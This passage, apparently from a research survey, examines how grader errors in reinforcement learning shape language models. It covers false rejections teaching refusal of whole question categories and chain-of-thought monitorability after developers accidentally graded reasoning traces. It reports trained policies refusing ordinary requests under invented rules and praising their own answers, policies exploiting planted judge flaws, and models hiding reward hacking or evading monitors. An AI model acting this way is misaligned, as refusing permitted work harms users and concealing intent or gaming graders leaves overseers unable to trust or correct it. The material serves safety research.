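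The 750 training questions included 17 about capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of these correctly. The Qwen judge at the 35% cut rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of the present-day ones. With three other judges at the same cut, it refused to name 89–94% of the former-state capitals. With random rejections that produced as much abstention, it refused to name 50%. The Qwen policy refused to name 53–82% with the judges and 19% with random rejections.

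To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, the researchers changed them by hand in a copy of a judge's rejections and left the rest of the grader unchanged. They ran this test with a strict grader that accepted 35% of answers and, for Llama only, with a lenient one that accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

| Grader | Correct answers rejected, of 12 | Llama: known capitals refused | Qwen: known capitals refused |
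|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Lenient | 0 | 5% | – |
| Lenient | 12 | 90% | – |

The lenient test is more convincing because Llama rarely abstained on other questions. It used three runs per condition. All three runs with the twelve answers rejected lost at least 79% of the capitals, while the other runs lost at most 13%. The strict results are noisier. With none of the twelve answers rejected, one Llama run still lost 54% of the capitals and the other lost 9%.

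The reward for abstaining may explain part of the effect. If the grader rejects four of the twelve correct answers and nearly always rejects the five wrong ones, it accepts about 8 of 17 answers on former states, or 47%. A policy that treats former states as one group then gets a higher average reward by abstaining on all of them. This can't explain the whole effect, since Qwen refused only 41% of the capitals in that condition. Yue and Vance also tested a rule based on expected reward, and it did not explain the differences between judges.

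The policies refused more than their judges would have rejected. Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that a judge at the 35% cut would have accepted. Training had not removed this knowledge, however. When the researchers blocked refusal wording, the Llama policies trained with the Qwen judge gave the right capital in 94% of the cases they had refused.

The effect also appeared in questions asking which country a place is in. On new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly almost every time before training, policies trained with the judges refused 83%. Policies trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

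Even training with an answer key can make models abstain too often if the key rejects too many correct answers. On the NQ-open dataset, the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that a more careful audit accepted. These rejections were spread over all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to abstain in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs abstained on every question.

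### Why the usual measures missed the loss

Developers would normally monitor how often a policy abstains and how accurate its answers are. The judges changed which answers the policies withheld but had little effect on how many. Across all three datasets, policies trained with judges at the 35% cut withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained at the same rate.

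A lost category can also be too small to notice. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary PopQA test questions were about capitals of former states that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would add 1.5 percentage points to its abstention rate. In the lenient test, rejecting the twelve answers lowered the average reward, measured with the answer key, from 74.1 to 71.4. A careful comparison might have revealed a problem, but it would not have shown that a category was missing.

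The table gives results for Llama on PopQA. The reward uses the true answers, whatever the grader accepted.

| Grader in training | Abstentions | Reward | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, cut of 0.5 | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
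| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |
| Vote of five judges, 35% cut | 65% | 67.6 | 95% |
| Policy's own majority answer | 20% | 82.9 | 11% |

The key-matched cut earned almost as much as the cut of 0.5 and reduced wrong answers from 18 to 6 per 100 questions, but it also lost an average of 42% of the former-state capitals. That loss ranged from 10% to 68% over five runs, so a developer who trained only once could easily miss the problem or overestimate it.

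Yue and Vance recommend that, before training, researchers collect answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. Someone must choose the right kinds, and at the key-matched cut the count did not predict which kinds Llama would refuse. Breaking down refusals by kind after training is more direct.

### A vote of judges and a vote of samples

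A majority vote can overrule one judge's odd opinions. Yue and Vance trained policies with the majority verdict of their five judges, adjusted to accept 35% of answers. The vote distinguished right from wrong answers better than any single judge did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former states. The trained policies refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they could name before training.

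The judges often rejected the same correct answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Voting removes errors that judges make independently, so it would not remove these shared errors.

The experiment doesn't rule out a less strict jury. Because the vote was more accurate, it could accept more answers without accepting more wrong ones. At one such setting, it would have rejected only two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but the researchers did not train with that setting. In the strict test, four rejections were enough to make Llama lose most of the category, so the looser vote might help Qwen more.

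Grading against the policy's own majority answer worked better. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, that answer was treated as correct, whether or not it was true. Otherwise, only abstaining earned a reward. This method needs no judge, and its average reward over three datasets was within 0.2 points of the average with the real answer key. Policies trained this way abstained on about 10% of the former-state capitals they had known.

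The majority grader fails when the policy is confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were correct only 47% of the time. The grader rewarded them anyway, and the policy scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 matching samples fixed this, but choosing that threshold requires some questions with known answers.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

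The errors in the capitals experiment were mostly false rejections. Other researchers have studied false acceptances that a policy can trigger through what it writes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such flaws in a judge that scored written responses with a rubric. A second judge looked for one feature (certain words, a blessing, a fixed format, or praise of the response itself), and the training code added 0.5 to the score if it was present. The researchers also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy started optimizing for the bonus.

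The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the flaw in six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. This fits trait hitchhiking, in which a feature spreads because it accompanies rewarded work, though the pattern is based on only six runs.

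The damage also varied by flaw. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, training without a planted flaw raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and to 43.2 with a bonus for a blessing.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a policy will exploit before training starts. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference. The researchers tested 14 patterns of worthless response that some judges accept, and calculated each pattern's exposure:

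exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × false acceptance rate

Suppose a judge accepts pattern A 60% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time. If the policy writes A in 3% of its responses and B in 0.5%, then with 256 responses per step, A earns about 4.6 rewards per step and B about 1.2. A should dominate the policy's responses first, even though the judge is more likely to accept B when it appears.

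The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three runs with the unmodified policy showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on data containing known amounts of the patterns. Of the 36 main runs, including the three without added patterns, 12 led to exploitation. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false acceptance rate in only six. In ten further runs, predictions recorded beforehand were right nine times.

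Exposure predicts only which pattern takes over first. In several runs, another pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it. Once most responses in a GRPO group show the first pattern, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate has a positive advantage.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. In standard GRPO, an empty response has an advantage of 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.5 if the judge also accepts five others. Each mistaken reward therefore has a much larger effect on a policy that rarely solves the problems correctly. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

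These results support the idea that the danger of a flaw in the judge also depends on the policy. They are weaker evidence about how policies exploit flaws on their own, because the fine-tuning supplied patterns the policy would otherwise have had to find by chance. The method also requires researchers to list the patterns in advance.

### Accurate judges that make poor rewards

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to its value in training. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges using the same starting policies. One judged 97.9% of the policy's answers correctly and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the worthless patterns, which were too rare among ordinary answers to affect its test result.

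Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied the problem at Meta with general requests that have no single right answer. The reference judge, a large model called gpt-oss-120b, rated responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its ratings and then supplied the reward for training other policies. Some of these smaller judges gave a rating directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers trained most of the reasoning judges on the reference judge's reasoning, then with reinforcement learning.

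For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the reference judge on test examples, where 100 is perfect, and the reference judge's assessment of the policies trained using that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Never became high |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Never became high |
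| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge did not by itself predict whether training would succeed. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more closely than the successful 4B judge did, but policies trained with the 14B judge received high ratings only from that judge. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed this outcome.

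The reasoning judges' apparent success was also misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, justified the refusal with an invented rule and assessed its own response favourably. The reference judge still rated such responses highly after the researchers revised its instructions to target this trick. A third judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a public benchmark.

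In the 2022 scaling-law experiments, a growing gap between the training score and the reference score reveals reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the same kind of gap and argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove it. This is correct if the bias shifts all scores equally. But if a policy learns to write text that fools both judges, both scores rise and the gap can stay small, so people need to read some of the responses to notice the reward hacking.

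In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's arithmetic answer would be correct. The probe, a simple classifier, read the model's internal activations at the end of the reasoning trace. It ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 98% of the time, and using it to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

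The probe failed as a training reward. Over 100 steps, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the policy's accuracy during training fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run from a weaker starting model, the policy learned to fill every trace with the phrases and numbered steps that had previously accompanied correct answers. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the collapse, but no such check is available for a forecast when the model writes it. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the students did not repeat the reward experiment on a larger model.

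### From graded answers to graded traces

None of these experiments planted known errors in a judge of reasoning traces. Han and colleagues planted faults in traces to train TraceLift's reward model, but they did not plant known errors in the model itself and measure what the policy learned from them. Experiments on answers therefore give only indirect evidence of what happens when a trace judge gives low scores to a whole kind of argument.

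In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined naturally occurring errors in models that score each step of a trace. One widely used model accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. A new training method that directly compares correct and incorrect steps reduced the share of incorrect steps accepted to 47%, and the researchers report more accurate results when the improved model guided search or training. Because the method retrained the whole evaluator, the gain cannot be attributed to correcting one kind of error.

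Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances do more harm, and that false rejections mostly slow a policy down. Their proof concerns choosing one response from a large number of samples. If a share s of responses is correct, and a and b are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, the chance of choosing a correct response approaches

s(1 − b) / [s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a]

With s = 0.5, a = 0.2 and no false rejections, the limit is 83%. Raising the false rejection rate b to 0.4 lowers it to 75%. False rejections therefore lower the limit as well as slow the search, unless there are no false acceptances, which is the case the proof covers. They can do more harm in training because the policy applies what it learned from them to new questions, as in the example of the twelve rejected capitals.

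A trace judge could plausibly have a similar effect. If it often rejected sound arguments from past regulatory decisions, a policy might stop using them in merger forecasts, even where they were the best evidence. The policy could always switch to another style of argument, much as Yue and Vance's policies could always abstain. Their result on long answers also suggests that preferences about form would spread easily, since every trace has a length and a tone. However, Yue and Vance could not test the effect on open-ended requests with an option to refuse, because the judges' mistaken rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

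*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a 0.5-billion-parameter policy rewarded only for its reasoning steps on mathematics problems often wrote steps that were individually plausible but contradicted each other. Grading short answers cannot reveal this kind of failure, which is another reason not to assume that traces behave like answers.

Researchers could test the inference by adapting the experiment on the twelve capitals. They would choose sound traces that share one kind of argument, reverse the judge's verdicts on a few of them and leave all other verdicts unchanged. After training, they would count how often the policy used that argument on new questions where it was relevant. A control with the same number of reversed verdicts spread over unrelated traces would separate the effect of penalizing that argument from the effect of a stricter judge. Comparing forecasts with later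 outcomes would show whether using the argument less often made the policy less accurate.

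## Reports from released models whose reasoning was graded

Developers read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour as well as to improve answers. For example, a coding model might write that it plans to alter the tests instead of fixing the program, and a monitor, usually another language model, can flag the plan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Rewarding traces can reduce monitorability, and in 2026 several developers disclosed that they had accidentally rewarded traces when training models they released.

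### Why rewarding a trace conflicts with reading it

Training often rewards a model for keeping signs of bad intent out of its answers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper from several laboratories, the model's reasoning trace may still contain those signs, which makes it worth monitoring.

Rewarding the trace weakens this advantage. If a judge marks down any merger forecast whose trace admits to guessing, the policy can raise its rating by guessing less or by no longer admitting it. A judge that sees only the trace may not be able to tell which happened. By 2025, researchers had found that strong training pressure on traces can teach a model to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

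Likelihood gain creates the same incentive even without a judge. Suppose a policy invents a source to support a forecast of 70%, and 70% happens to be the true probability. If the policy presents the source as real in its trace, the scorer moves from 50% to 70% and the average gain is 0.08 nats. If the policy admits that it invented the source, the scorer ignores the source and the gain is zero. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, so it rewards the policy here for a lie that made the scorer's probability more accurate.

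### OpenAI's accidental grading

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that in some of its reinforcement learning, the language models that graded transcripts could read the reasoning traces. Their scores contributed to the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the disclosure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of the model's work on a task). The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such grading automatically and ran it on past training.

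OpenAI investigated the damage in three ways, first by comparing graders that could see the trace with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that could not see it and had slightly different prompts, so seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the reward.

Over the affected stages of training, OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines this score as the share of cases with the target behaviour that a monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

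OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately rewarded properties of the trace, such as sounding more confident. These properties did not change under various amounts of training. All but one of the experiments applied this pressure to more samples than the training of any affected released model had. OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

### What the evidence could not exclude

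The Redwood reviewer mostly agrees and estimates that the investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

For example, two graders that cannot see the trace might disagree 3% of the time only because their prompts differ. A comparison with that much noise could not rule out that seeing the trace changes 1% of scores. Whether such weak pressure matters depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

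The reviewer also describes a policy that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower reward each time. Over the run, it could learn to stop mentioning those goals while its traces otherwise stayed the same. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such statements or that something similarly concerning happened.

Under the exponential-weights update used earlier, this would barely change the averages. Suppose 0.1% of trajectories mention such a goal, the grader reads 1.5% of trajectories, and each mention it reads reduces the reward by one point. Mentions then lose 0.015 points on average. With a step size of 1, they become ten times rarer after about 154 updates, but the policy's average reward rises by less than 0.00002. A monitorability score based on other kinds of behaviour would not change.

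The review overstates the pressure in this scenario because it multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 in 10,000, when the product is 1.5 in 100,000. The reviewer argues that OpenAI's training was so large that even such a small fraction of it might exceed the training in almost all research on how quickly monitorability declines. That argument is weaker when the fraction is a tenth as large, but nobody outside OpenAI can settle it without the missing compute figures.

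Even in this scenario, the trace would probably reveal a plan to do damage, because the policy would have learned only to stop stating its goals unprompted. Developers would lose evidence that the model was misaligned, which they need before they use its outputs to train a successor. OpenAI's experiments on confident wording can't rule this out, since training may change some properties of a trace faster than others. The reviewer suggests repeating the experiments with rare statements about misaligned goals.

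### Disclosures by Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has reported similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases:

- A technical error exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- An earlier error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
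- Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

The article suggests that inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would probably have revealed the largest error. If an error affects 8% of samples, there is a 99.98% chance that at least one of the 100 will contain it. At OpenAI's 1.5%, the chance is 78%, and at 0.01% it is only 1%. A more sensitive check is to change only the trace, keep the rest of the trajectory the same, and see whether the reward changes. Software can do this for many thousands of samples.

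The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, partly because OpenAI's models often described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that graders had been reading some of the traces. The traces were candid, so outsiders could not tell from them that this was happening.

Google's evidence is more worrying, although it comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. While the reward depended partly on the model's thoughts, features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as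 common, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the thoughts, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Of the developers' disclosures, this comparison is the best evidence that grading traces can cause concealment. It also shows that a modest run can be enough to cause it when the pressure acts directly on the behaviour in question. It does not establish that the smaller exposure in OpenAI's or Anthropic's released models had the same effect.

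### Keeping graders away from the trace

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. They also recommend that live monitors still look for misaligned actions and be able to pause a run automatically.

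Under this rule, a grader has to recognise cheating from the model's actions and output. If a coding model deletes a failing test, the grader can penalise the deletion but not a stated plan to delete the test. For forecasts, the rule would permit a Brier reward and forbid most of the process rewards described so far, including the segment scores Chai and colleagues used.

Redwood Research notes in its article on Anthropic that the company's risk report made little use of the monitorability of reasoning traces in its safety case, so preserving monitorability was not a top priority.

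### Scoring something other than the private trace

A developer who wants better reasoning without grading the private trace could have the policy write a separate rationale after it finishes thinking. In the merger example, the judge would see a page of argument with its sources, and only a monitor would read the notes written before it. Gurung and Lapata tested whether a similar separation was useful by scoring a chapter plan but not the reasoning before it. They did not test whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour.

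Some pressure would probably reach the notes anyway, because the same network writes both texts. The Redwood reviewer notes that rewarding outputs has been observed to change traces too, and considers it very plausible that this matters more than OpenAI's small accident. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood similarly guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning largely because they don't clearly separate thinking from output. A polished rationale may also differ from the reasoning that produced the forecast, so a good rating for the rationale is weak evidence about the reasoning.

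Another option is to exclude the private trace from the update, as Singh, Reddy and Chopra did by masking it in their football experiment. They report that the reasoning survived training, but their experiment gave the model no reason to conceal anything. Masking also gives up much of the benefit of process rewards, because a high rating for a careful trace would directly reinforce only the forecast that followed, not the reasoning itself. Developers could combine masking with a scored rationale, which would leave only indirect pressure on the trace through the shared network. None of the experiments described so far tested that combination.

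### Using scores to select data or to audit

Developers can also leave trace scores out of the reward and use them only to choose examples for later training. Chai and colleagues did this in their imitation stage, but they measured the effect on forecasts, not on monitorability.

Selecting traces for training exerts the same kind of pressure as rewarding them. Suppose 10% of traces admit to a guess, and a filter keeps half of these and 90% of the others. Admissions then make up 5.8% of the selected data. If the trained model reproduces that share exactly and the developer repeats the process, the share falls to 1.9% after three rounds in total. A model trained on an earlier model's traces can also pick up that model's habits of concealment, even if nobody grades the new model's traces.

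Auditing applies less pressure because the scores are not used to change training examples or update the model. OpenAI already uses reasoning traces and actions to monitor its models, and its *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags throughout reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses the flags in investigations and in deciding whether to continue or modify a run.

Those decisions still select for models that raise fewer flags. Choosing the best of eight finished runs provides at most three bits of selection (log₂ 8), far less than thousands of updates can provide. But if developers change the data or the graders after every flag and then keep training, the selection pressure grows with each change. The projected audit correction of Moya and colleagues would also count as training on the trace if its auditors read traces, because the update uses their verdicts.

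An audit can fail even when the policy has not learned to evade it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning trace. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the trace. The monitored model's explanations may have persuaded the monitor, or models from the same family may share blind spots. In either case, auditors should compare results with and without the trace before assuming that more text helps.

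### Rewarding traces for being informative

Some rewards could improve monitorability rather than reduce it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. Its measure, mutual information, is an average likelihood gain calculated for the model's output instead of the realised outcome. A trace that argues for 70% before the model bets at 95% would therefore earn little reward, although it can earn full reward under ordinary likelihood gain.

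Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the trace. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it doesn't directly reward the policy for fooling one.

The model still has an incentive to write whatever makes its output predictable. A phrase could help a language model predict the output without being clear to a person, and the reward does not favour mentioning a goal that leaves the output unchanged. The results are promising for keeping traces consistent with answers, but they don't address the Redwood reviewer's concern about rare statements of intent. They also don't show what would happen if developers added a reward for forecasting accuracy that favoured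 different traces.

### Why comparing releases is not enough

Released OpenAI models have become harder to monitor, but the accident is only one possible cause. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its traces and was less likely to include incriminating information in them, though most of the evidence came from tests in which it was instructed to evade monitors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

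*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) identifies several other causes. It examines two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their traces contain. Models that predict text better before reinforcement learning tend to need less written reasoning, as do models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the trace. A new release can differ from the last in all these ways at once.

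A decline between releases may therefore have a cause other than grading, and a score may stay stable because another change offset the damage from grading. Comparing tasks within one model has a similar problem. A reader's comment on Redwood's Anthropic article quotes a statement that the exposure was limited to computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering environments. Mythos's traces on these tasks might differ from its traces on programming, but the tasks call for different reasoning, and habits learned on one can spread to the other.

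A matched run avoids most of these problems. The developer would train the same starting model with the same tasks and settings, changing only whether the grader sees the trace. OpenAI's repeat of the GPT-5.4 Instant training came closest among the released models, but a general monitorability score could still miss a rare change. If statements of a misaligned goal fell from 0.1% of trajectories to 0.01%, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take roughly 5,400 trajectories from each run, provided the monitor recognised every such statement. Reading them would cost little compared with training a frontier model a second time. Repeated runs can also differ by chance, so one extra run might not be enough.
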